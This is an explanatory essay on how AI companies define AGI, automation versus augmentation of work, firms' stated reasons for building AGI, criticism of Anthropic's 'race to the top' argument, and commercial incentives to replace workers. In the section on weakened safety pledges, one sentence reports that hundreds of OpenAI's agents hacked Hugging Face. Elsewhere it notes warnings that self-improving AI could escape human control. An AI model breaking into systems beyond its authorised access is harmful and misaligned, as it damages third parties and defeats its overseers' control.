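# Why AI companies pursue artificial general intelligence, and whether automating human labour is the right goal

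## What is AGI, and what else could AI be built to do?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Earlier AI systems did one thing well, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Several leading AI companies have declared AGI their goal. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published two frameworks for measuring progress toward it. Whether AGI is a good goal depends a great deal on what the term means, and the companies define it differently. OpenAI's best-known definition is about outperforming people at paid work, while Google DeepMind's frameworks measure ability, whether or not it is used in paid work.

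### Three kinds of definition

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition sets a high bar and has the advantage that economic value can be measured. But some abilities that are part of intelligence have no clear price, and a system produces economic value only when someone uses it. For example, a machine that could do a doctor's job would add nothing to the economy of a country that banned its use.

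OpenAI's wording has varied. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, on the company's website, describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), promised to put "truly general AI" into as many hands as possible but did not define it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites press reports that OpenAI's agreement with its investor Microsoft defines AGI as AI that can make $100 billion in profits.

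*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) classifies AI systems on a grid of performance and generality instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of non-physical tasks over which it performs that well. A general system's rating is the minimum level it reaches on most tasks, so excelling at mathematics does not raise the rating of a system that is poor at everything else.

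| Level | Performance | Narrow example, 2023 | General example, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers such as Grammarly | None |
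| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A general system at level 5 would be a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues think most older definitions of AGI fit level 2, but they put OpenAI's threshold of labour replacement at level 4. A company that pursues AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it is therefore trying to build something much more capable than an ordinary skilled worker.

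The remaining approach defines AGI by comparison with the human mind. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, call a system AGI if it can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They score systems on ten broad abilities taken from the psychology of intelligence testing, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each ability counts for 10% of the total, and a system that scores 100% is AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5 scored 57% two years later. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what one has recently learned.

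Hendrycks and colleagues keep economics out of their definition of AGI. They point out that the iPhone earns billions, but nobody thinks it is generally intelligent. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a machine that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

Google DeepMind has since moved in the same direction. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) proposes testing systems on ten mental faculties and comparing the results with those of a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. With this comparison group, a system could beat the median adult on all ten faculties and still be unable to do a radiologist's job, since the median adult cannot do it either.

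Claims about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, show how much these definitions differ. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, recalls that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced the arrival of AGI in 2023, arguing that language models could already do things nobody had directly trained them to do. If breadth alone is enough, they were right, and AGI had arrived even before they announced it. That breadth puts those models at level 1 on DeepMind's grid, and Astra is surely at least at that level. It is harder to tell whether Astra has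 reached level 2, because Morris and colleagues never specified which tasks a system must be tested on or what share of them it must pass.

Astra is valuable help, but it falls some way short of AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, which requires outperforming people at most paid work. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article from the Chinese business press, Astra can work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at an 80% success rate.

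Astra would probably fall short on human-like cognition too, for a different reason. In unfamiliar settings it invents its own notation and works more efficiently than the median person, but Huxiu reports that it then discards the notation and cannot build on it in the next task. GPT-5 lost a tenth of the marks for what looks like the same gap in memory.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that whether a system counts as AGI depends on which family of definitions one applies. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argue that the term is too vague to guide research at all.

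### One job, and several ways to build the machine

In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) uses the job of a radiologist, who reads X-rays and other scans, to distinguish two purposes for AI. He writes that software may read mammograms better than a radiologist does, but that O*NET, an American database of occupations, lists twenty-six other tasks for the job. These include comforting a worried patient and agreeing a care plan with other doctors.

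Automation means that a machine does a task instead of a person. For example, a hospital might let software read a mammogram and send out the result without a radiologist looking at it. Augmentation means that a machine helps a person do a task better, or do something new, while the person stays involved. The software might mark a suspicious patch for the radiologist to assess, or detect a pattern people can't see so that the radiologist can warn a patient years earlier. Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, argues that machines that copy what workers already do weaken their bargaining power by making them easier to replace. The trap in his title, "The Turing Trap", is a society in which workers have lost the power to improve their lives.

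Automation and augmentation are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. If the software clears the plainly healthy scans by itself, it has automated a task. It has also augmented the radiologist's job if she now spends the morning on difficult cases, but the same software would not do so if the hospital dismissed half its radiologists. So it helps to distinguish automating a task from full automation, in which machines can do, and mostly do, all the work that now earns people a wage.

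How much the machine does unasked is a separate matter. A tool answers, predicts or assists under human direction and pursues no goals of its own. An agent pursues a goal over many steps and acts without approval of each one. Morris and colleagues set out a scale between them, which is easy to follow in the radiology department:

- As a tool, the software sharpens an image when the radiologist tells it to.
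- As a consultant, it offers a second opinion, but only on request.
- As a collaborator, it works through the case with the radiologist as an equal.
- As an expert, it runs the case and turns to the radiologist for guidance.
- As an agent, it reads the scan, orders the follow-up, writes the report and books the biopsy.

Better systems make greater autonomy possible but not compulsory. Morris and colleagues stress that designers and users choose how much autonomy to grant, and may sensibly grant less than the system could handle. OpenAI's goal already includes a high degree of autonomy, because its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems". DeepMind's levels and the test devised by Hendrycks and colleagues don't require this, so a system could in principle meet either standard while a hospital used it purely as a tool.

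AI systems also differ in breadth. A specialised model handles one kind of problem, so one trained only on breast scans can't write to the patient afterwards. A general-purpose model such as Astra, which was trained on broad data, can draft the letter, summarise the medical history and write the department's software. Specialised systems often improve quickly at their own tasks but struggle with the unexpected, which is Brynjolfsson's main concession to the builders of human-like AI. A broader system isn't necessarily more skilled. A pocket calculator is narrow but superhuman, as Musser notes, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. In *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the DeepMind grid for offering only "narrow" and "general", and propose five levels based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. A model that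 read every kind of scan would fall somewhere in the middle.

These choices can be made independently. A hospital could let a specialised model run unsupervised, or have its radiologists consult a general-purpose one as a reference. AGI as the charter defines it is one of many combinations, a general and autonomous system that outperforms the people who now do the work. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) describe AGI as the completion of a project to automate human labour, and they sketch an alternative project. One of their proposals is the "white box agent", which shows its sources, assumptions and uncertainties as it works so that a person can step in partway through. In radiology, it might show which earlier scan it had used for comparison and which parts of its reading were uncertain. It would still be an agent, but its purpose would be to augment the radiologist's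 work.

### Machines that imitate people, machines that extend them

AI researchers have wanted to build machines that do what people do since the field began. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed an "imitation game", in which a machine succeeds if a questioner cannot tell its written answers from a person's. John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a proposal for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The workshop's premise was that a machine could simulate every aspect of learning and intelligence. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever cite this conjecture as the background to their company. Nils Nilsson, another pioneer, argued that real human-level AI would necessarily mean that machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. He also proposed employment as a test of success, which is close to the definition in OpenAI's charter.

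By the 1990s, funding had dried up and "AI" had come to mean rule-based programs for narrow problems. In Musser's account, the researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that anyone who talked about real thinking machines was taken for "a nutcase". Goertzel and some like-minded colleagues wanted a name for the original aim of building such machines. In 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence" as the title of a book Goertzel was preparing, which came out in 2007. The group learned only around 2005 that a physicist, Mark Gubrud, had used the phrase in a little-noticed 1997 paper on military technology. Gubrud's AGI was already a substitute for people, usable wherever industrial or military operations would otherwise need a human mind. The definition in the 2007 book, quoted by Burnell and colleagues, is about solving and learning to solve new problems,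 and doesn't mention jobs. Companies such as OpenAI took up the term in the 2010s.

The other tradition is nearly as old. In 1960 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider published the essay "Man-Computer Symbiosis". He had kept track of his own working hours and found that most of his "thinking" time went on searching, calculating and plotting graphs. He proposed that computers take over this drudgery while people set the goals and judged the results. He thought machines might well outdo the brain eventually, but that the partnership could last anywhere from ten to five hundred years before then.

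Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, made the case in a 1962 report on "augmenting human intellect", and then built the equipment. In 1968 he showed an audience in San Francisco the mouse, clickable links and two people editing one document from different places. Several of his staff moved to Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, which turned these ideas into something like the modern personal computer. Nobody designed the spreadsheet or the word processor to imitate a person. Unger and Narayanan place their own programme in this tradition, which survives in the study of human-computer interaction, and concede that it is now a minority position.

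### What the best systems could do by December 2026

AGI is no longer a remote prospect under any of the three kinds of definition. The measurements below date from July to October 2026, so they are best read as minimum estimates for December.

AI systems are strongest in mathematics. In September OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company says an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra generated the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to figures AGI Society collected. Such a large difference between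 set-ups is a reason to treat any single benchmark number with some care.

AI's progress on ordinary paid work is slow only by comparison. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) at the research group Epoch AI gave models the organisation's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standard expected of staff. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with an average of 65%. In an earlier, smaller trial, the AI of the time failed every task that one Epoch researcher set it.

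AI systems score lower on the Remote Labor Index, a harsher test from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis, which took the professionals who first did them a median of 11.5 hours. Human reviewers give no partial credit and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the finished work. In October 2025 the best system produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 did so on 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report on the centre's results.

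## What reasons do AI companies give for building AGI?

AI companies have explained why they want to build AGI, mostly in essays by their chief executives. OpenAI argues mainly that AGI would increase prosperity. Google DeepMind's founders thought that general intelligence would help with every other problem. Anthropic (the company behind the Claude models) puts medicine first among the benefits, and Meta promises to make individuals more powerful. Anthropic also argues, as OpenAI did before it, that somebody is going to build powerful AI, so careful people should be in the lead. That argument is more about who should build AGI than about whether AGI is worth having, and it has drawn fierce criticism.

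### Abundance

OpenAI's 2018 charter gives little argument for AGI. It assumes the benefits will be large and promises to share them. The economic case comes from Altman's later essays, above all *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025). He argues that ideas and energy have long been the main limits on human progress, and that as machines take over the building of data centres, the cost of intelligence should fall towards the cost of electricity. With abundant intelligence and energy, and good governance, he thinks people could in theory have anything else.

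This assumes that a lack of intelligence is holding the economy back, which isn't obvious in every sector. A housing shortage, for example, may owe more to planning law than to a lack of ideas. It also assumes that the gains will reach people who don't own data centres. Altman accepts that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but expects the world to grow rich so quickly that it can consider policies it never could before. That prediction depends on political decisions, which cheaper computing won't guarantee.

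Altman has since paid more attention to who gains from AGI. In *Our principles*, from April 2026, he wrote that governments may need new economic models if everyone is to share in the wealth, and warned against a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence. Two months later, in *Built for broad benefit*, he and OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" because it would be both unfulfilling and dangerous (Altman and Pachocki, 2026).

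That is in tension with OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as outperforming people at most paid work, and with the essay's first goal, an automated AI researcher. OpenAI could reply that building a machine able to do most jobs doesn't commit anyone to giving it all of them. But Altman and Pachocki describe the work left to people only in general terms, such as setting direction and applying judgment, and they don't explain what would stop a customer from automating that too.

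OpenAI's official mission also no longer mentions safety. American non-profits describe their mission in a yearly tax form, and Fortune (2026) counted six changes of wording across OpenAI's nine forms, with the last change removing safety altogether. Only the sentence about benefiting all of humanity remains, as the programmer Willison (2026) noted in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. A tax form is weak evidence of how a company behaves, though, and OpenAI still writes about safety elsewhere. It says the new wording serves the same goal.

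### One method for every problem

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and still runs it, used to describe its plan as solving intelligence, then using it to solve everything else. The idea was that most hard problems remain unsolved because people are too few and too slow to search through all the possible answers, so one general learning method would be worth more than any number of separate inventions. The company's later mission statement, about building AI responsibly to benefit humanity, is blander, but Hassabis still thinks of superintelligent AI as the ultimate tool for scientific discovery.

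DeepMind's record only partly supports him. Its most celebrated scientific result, AlphaFold, is a specialised model that can't do most of a biologist's work. It is good evidence that machine learning carries over from board games to biology, but it doesn't show that one system has to do everything. General-purpose models are better evidence for his view, since they now prove theorems too. But mathematics is an easier test than biology, because proving a theorem doesn't require slow experiments such as growing cells.

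### Cures

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who began his career as a biologist, asks in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* how much extra intelligence helps when other things are scarce. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring pilots. In biology, good data are scarce, experiments take time, and the body's chemistry is complex and hard to observe clearly. Amodei dislikes the term AGI and instead uses "powerful AI", which he describes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

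Amodei concludes that the geniuses would still help enormously, because he estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things. The same few people tend to make these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. The discoveries also come later than they could. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei therefore guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent, and give us 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He is very sceptical that it could deliver a century's progress in one year, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

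Amodei acknowledges that his argument involves guesswork, and his CRISPR example can be read another way. If thousands of capable biologists overlooked CRISPR for 25 years, the obstacle may have been a lack of attention or funding, which more intelligence wouldn't automatically fix. He also argues for a "virtual biologist" that does everything biologists do, rather than a tool that analyses their data, but people disagree about whether cures require one.

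In 2024, Amodei counted the five to ten years from the arrival of powerful AI. He now writes, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. One reason he gives for the urgency is that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later.

### Superintelligence for everyone

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argues in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay from August 2026, that everyone should have superintelligence to use as they like. His reason is that most progress has come from people pursuing their own aims, often outside established institutions, as the Wright brothers did in their bicycle shop. CBS News' *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence* quotes his aim of sharing superintelligence "with as many people and businesses as possible". Zuckerberg writes that its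 greatest contribution will be "invention, not automation", and that a balance of power between its many users will keep the world safe.

However, that list includes businesses. A system that helps one customer invent a drug can help another lay off its accounts department, and Meta won't decide how customers use it. The claim about safety also depends on defences keeping up with attacks. Altman, who also wants everyone on Earth to have a personal AGI, accepts that very capable models may make it easier to create new pathogens, and that society will have to build defences against them.

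Zuckerberg criticises his rivals in part of his essay. He writes that he does not understand why anyone who believes AI will eliminate most jobs "would rush to build that future", and he distrusts the idea that only an extreme concentration of power can be safe. The companies also disagree about how many decisions people should eventually hand to AI. Mills (2026) reports in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that leaders at Meta and OpenAI have spoken out against a handover that some Anthropic staff expect and often welcome. Anthropic's spokesperson responded that Amodei has often argued for human control.

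### The case for leading

All of these reasons assume that AGI would be a good thing if it went well. Anthropic's other argument is for people who are afraid that it won't. It starts from a claim in Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), that humanity is entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supplies most of the rest, which comes to this:

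- Many organisations can build powerful AI, authoritarian states perhaps among them, so one company can't prevent it by abstaining.
- How dangerous the result is depends on how carefully its builders train, test and restrain it.
- A careful company that succeeds commercially pushes its rivals to copy its precautions, and pushes harder if it is ahead.
- The danger it removes in this way is greater than the danger it adds by speeding everyone up.
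- It is possible to build AI safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, Amodei writes, it would stop.

Amodei calls it a "race to the top" when AI companies copy each other's precautions. For example, he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in a practice once a few candidates have given it as their reason. He denies that "race to the top" means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but he admits there is "a real tension" because a company at the front also accelerates the field.

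OpenAI had made a shorter version of the argument in its 2018 charter. The company wrote that it must be at the cutting edge to deal with AGI's effects on society, since "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". As a safeguard, OpenAI said it would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values and concern for safety and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

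That clause addressed a weakness in the argument. Several companies can each believe they are the most careful, but at most one can be right. If they all act on that belief, they create a race, and the race ensures that somebody will build powerful AI whatever any one company does. *Our principles* contains no such clause. In it, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious safety problems before going further, which is a much looser promise. OpenAI was still competing in August 2026, when the charter was still on its website.

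### Does the argument excuse the race it warns about?

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. They conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that the statement gained more than 1,000 signatures within a week, and that the share sale was the largest ever, at over $81 billion.

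The signatories include the founder of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier development, and Guillaume Verdon, whose movement wants AI as fast as possible. They disagree too much to have a common plan for what Anthropic should do instead, but they share a judgement of the company. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the organisers' case: Anthropic pitches self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage; in February it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, by dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally; and it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

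A company can, without contradiction, want to build a technology it considers both dangerous and unavoidable. Anthropic has always been open about holding this position, so the charge of hypocrisy is less damaging than it sounds. Its prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same prospectus as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan and claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. He adds that the company offers to slow down only if the whole industry does. A company in that position has a strong reason never to conclude that it should stop, but the case for leading depends on its being able to reach that conclusion.

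Anthropic's weakened pledges matter for a similar reason, since rivals can only copy precautions that survive commercial pressure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a retreat across the industry, roughly the opposite of a race to the top. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, blames competition, which he thinks makes every frontier company spend too little on safety. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Benton thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad partly through luck.

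In September, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, told the UN Security Council that AI companies admit to catastrophic risks but say they are locked in a race, according to the published text, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. A fortnight later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) asked the companies' staff to leave. He rejects both the argument that America must reach AGI before China and each company's belief that it alone would use the technology morally. In his view, no company and neither country is ready to build AI safely, so it makes little difference which of them leads.

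Bengio concedes that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than anyone outside. If the careful staff leave and the companies carry on without them, the result could be worse. His advice to leave is therefore good only if departures slow the companies down or work outside them is more valuable, as he believes it is. The governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. He is recruiting for it, so he has a personal interest in staff leaving.

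Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the November statement, is less sure that building AGI is always wrong. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, written as So8res (2026), he has no confident answer to whether someone may build something that threatens everyone because they would do it more safely than their competitors. But he argues that anyone who does build it has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

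Anthropic can point to some efforts of that kind. In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down and promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access, whether or not rivals did the same. In November he proposed laws that would include speed limits on self-improving AI, and announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might develop the technology first and because the benefits are so large. OpenAI's leaders have also asked for an international body that could slow development when necessary. By late July more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies had signed a public statement on pacing AI development, 533 of them from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI.

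In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race but points out that Anthropic is winning it and was preparing to tell investors of a $30 trillion market. The leading company has the least to lose from a slowdown that keeps every company in its current position. Karpf also notes that Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, responded favourably to Amodei's plan. Their responses are consistent with the start of a race to the top, but praising the plan doesn't commit them to following it.

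The case for leading the field depends on whether Anthropic restrains it more than it speeds it up, and the evidence so far favours the critics. Amodei himself writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors, and that this is happening at Anthropic too. As evidence of restraint, he offers stories about hiring and some very recent commitments. These don't prove his case, though he may turn out to be right.

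### Mission, marketing or ideology?

Some critics think the stated reasons are not the real ones. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls Anthropic's concern for safety a "veneer" that the company used to market itself and is now dropping. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres accuse the people building AGI of nearly the opposite, believing too strongly in their reasons for building it.

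In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to a family of overlapping movements. They include transhumanism, which hopes to remake human beings through technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people who might live in the far future. If AGI could lead to a vast and happy posthuman civilisation, then building it seems like a duty and the harm it does to people today seems small. Gebru and Torres find the roots of this outlook in twentieth-century eugenics. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026), Torres adds the democratic objection that the companies are deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent.

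This account has some historical support. In a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*, Altman wrote that humans would be the first species to design its own descendants. Mills reports that Musk has believed for more than a decade that people will be "like pet Labradors" to superintelligent machines, though Musk sees this as a reason to enhance the human brain. But the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true, and there is much more evidence now than in 2010 that machines could outthink people. The account also fits some companies better than others, since someone can want a cure for cancer without having any view about posthuman civilisation.

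The economist Daron Acemoglu uses "ideology" in a more ordinary sense. In *Power and Progress* (2023), he and Simon Johnson argue that a small group with money and prestige can persuade everyone else that its vision of a technology is the common good. They think today's vision puts machines that match people ahead of "machine usefulness", their term for something close to augmentation. One of their examples is Ferdinand de Lesseps, the builder of the Suez Canal, who believed in his methods so sincerely that he took them to Panama, where the project collapsed and some 20,000 people died.

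People can also sincerely believe what is convenient for them. Bengio admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. Most of what the companies do doesn't show whether they are sincere, because a believer and a profit-seeker would both raise money, hire the best people and build quickly. They would act differently when the mission conflicts with profit, such as when the company has to keep an old promise or when a legislator proposes a rule that would bind it. A promise to stop is easier to believe if the company has said in advance which test result would make it stop.

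On that standard, Anthropic's record is mixed. It dropped its commitments to pause just as they were becoming relevant, but later delayed a training run unilaterally. A month before that delay, it had filed a prospectus that, as Mowshowitz reads it, ruled out slowing down alone. The evidence from its legal structure is also mixed. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects most of the board, while the founders control 50.1% of the ordinary shareholder vote. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

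OpenAI does worse on its most demanding promise, since its newer principles omit the commitment to stop competing with a rival and help it. Meta has not yet faced a comparable test. If Zuckerberg means "invention, not automation", Meta should at some point turn down revenue from a product used mainly to replace staff. The test for DeepMind would be whether Google keeps funding science that helps none of its products.

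## What commercial incentives favour replacing workers?

Businesses spend far more on wages than on software. An AI company that sells tools competes for the software budget, but one that sells finished work can also compete for the payroll. This gives it an incentive to automate whole jobs, whatever its stated mission. The biggest figures overstate this incentive, because no company could collect the whole payroll and because helping workers can be just as profitable. But investors' expectations, American tax law and the way AI companies test their models all strengthen the incentive.

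### How large is the market for human work?

Mechanize, an American start-up, made the commercial case for replacing workers unusually openly when it launched in April 2025. It wants to "enable the full automation of the economy", which its founders think is coming anyway, and it called the potential market "absurdly large". *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports that the company put wages at about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. Mechanize planned to start with office work, which doesn't require robots.

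In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic expected to tell investors its total addressable market was above $30 trillion. A total addressable market is the yearly revenue a company would have if it won every sale it could in theory compete for. Dina (2026), in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*, explains that the figure is so large because it counts human labour as well as spending on software. $30 trillion is half of Mechanize's estimate of the world's wages, and more than twelve times what 191 listed American technology companies earned last year.

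Many analysts regard such figures as marketing. One, Fred Hickey, called the $30 trillion figure absurd because the whole American economy produces only $32.5 trillion a year. The world economy is a slightly fairer comparison, since Anthropic also sells abroad, but $30 trillion is still about a quarter of that. *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (Damodaran, 2026) calls the total addressable market a "gaming tool" for founders, venture capitalists and bankers. Damodaran had already dismissed a $22 trillion estimate for Elon Musk's xAI as "more hallucination than estimate". Uber had similarly claimed a $6 trillion market in 2019 by counting the value of every journey by private car and public transport on Earth.

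Wages can also overstate the size of the market, because they show what work costs when people do it. If software could do a $50,000 job for $5,000, and competitors offered the same, the AI companies would share $5,000 unless customers bought much more of that work. Alex Brunicki, an investor quoted in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’* (Nolan, 2026), expects cheaper models built for particular industries to put pressure on Anthropic's share.

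Brunicki also thinks professional investors will treat the $30 trillion figure as a kind of mission statement. If so, the figure, though exaggerated, still shows whose budgets Anthropic hopes to win.

Replacing workers could be lucrative even on a sceptic's figures. Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would replace no more than 5% of human work within ten years. He expected AI to become able to automate about 20% of the work in the American economy, and firms to automate about a quarter of that, as he explains in *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right* (2026). He admits that models have since improved much faster than he expected. Even 5% of the world's wages would be $3 trillion a year, more than those 191 technology companies earn between them, though AI companies would keep only part of it.

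### What an AI company earns from help and from replacement

A small example shows where the extra money comes from. Suppose a firm employs four clerks at a cost of $80,000 a year each, and AI can reliably take over a quarter of each clerk's tasks. The firm could dismiss one clerk and get the same amount of work from the other three. Or it could keep all four, who would have time to do a third more work. Assume this extra work is worth what the firm would have paid clerks to do it, about $107,000 a year.

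| What the AI company sells | How it sets the price | Revenue per year |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions for four clerks | $30 per clerk per month | $1,440 |
| Replacement of one clerk | A tenth of the $80,000 saved | $8,000 |
| Replacement of one clerk | Half of the $80,000 saved | $40,000 |
| Help for four clerks | A tenth of the value of the extra work | About $10,700 |

In this example, the AI company earns about 6 to 28 times as much from replacing a clerk as from the subscriptions, which gives it a commercial reason to try to replace workers. But if it could charge a tenth of the value in both cases, it would earn more by helping all four clerks than by replacing one. So assistance earns less here mainly because the monthly price is flat.

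However, the firm has to want a third more clerical work. A growing firm might, but a payroll department doesn't need to pay staff more often. A saved salary is also easier to find in the accounts than the value of extra work, so a salesperson can more easily justify a high price.

Many of Anthropic's customers already pay for its models by usage, as Fried (2026) reports in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO*. This weakens the incentive to replace workers, because Anthropic earns more when its models do more work, whether or not anybody loses a job. But usage pricing still favours autonomous agents, because an agent that works through the night uses far more computing than a person who asks a few questions during the day.

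### What Anthropic's prospectus adds

The $30 trillion figure comes from press reports about a planned pitch. The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 is better evidence of its business. An amended version, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *Anthropic S-1*, gives revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of the year. At that rate, Anthropic would take in about $44 billion in a full year, or roughly 0.15% of $30 trillion.

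The prospectus describes a broader purpose than taking over people's jobs. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its promise to "bring forth an age of miracles". As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. Workers whose jobs disappear seem to belong in that last group. But under Delaware law only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty, so the workers would have to rely on the goodwill of the company or its investors.

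Anthropic's operating loss was only $693 million in the first half of 2026, so the pressure it is under does not come from running out of money. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of this was an accounting adjustment that reflected the company's rising value.

The greater pressure comes from the revenue investors expect later. Damodaran calculates that Anthropic would need nearly $1.2 trillion a year in revenue within ten years to justify a price of $2 trillion, even if it kept a generous 30% of that revenue as profit after tax. According to an analyst quoted by Fried, businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on enterprise software. Anthropic could hardly take four-fifths of that, so most of the money would have to come from other budgets. Payroll is the obvious one, although drug development and consumer products are also possible sources.

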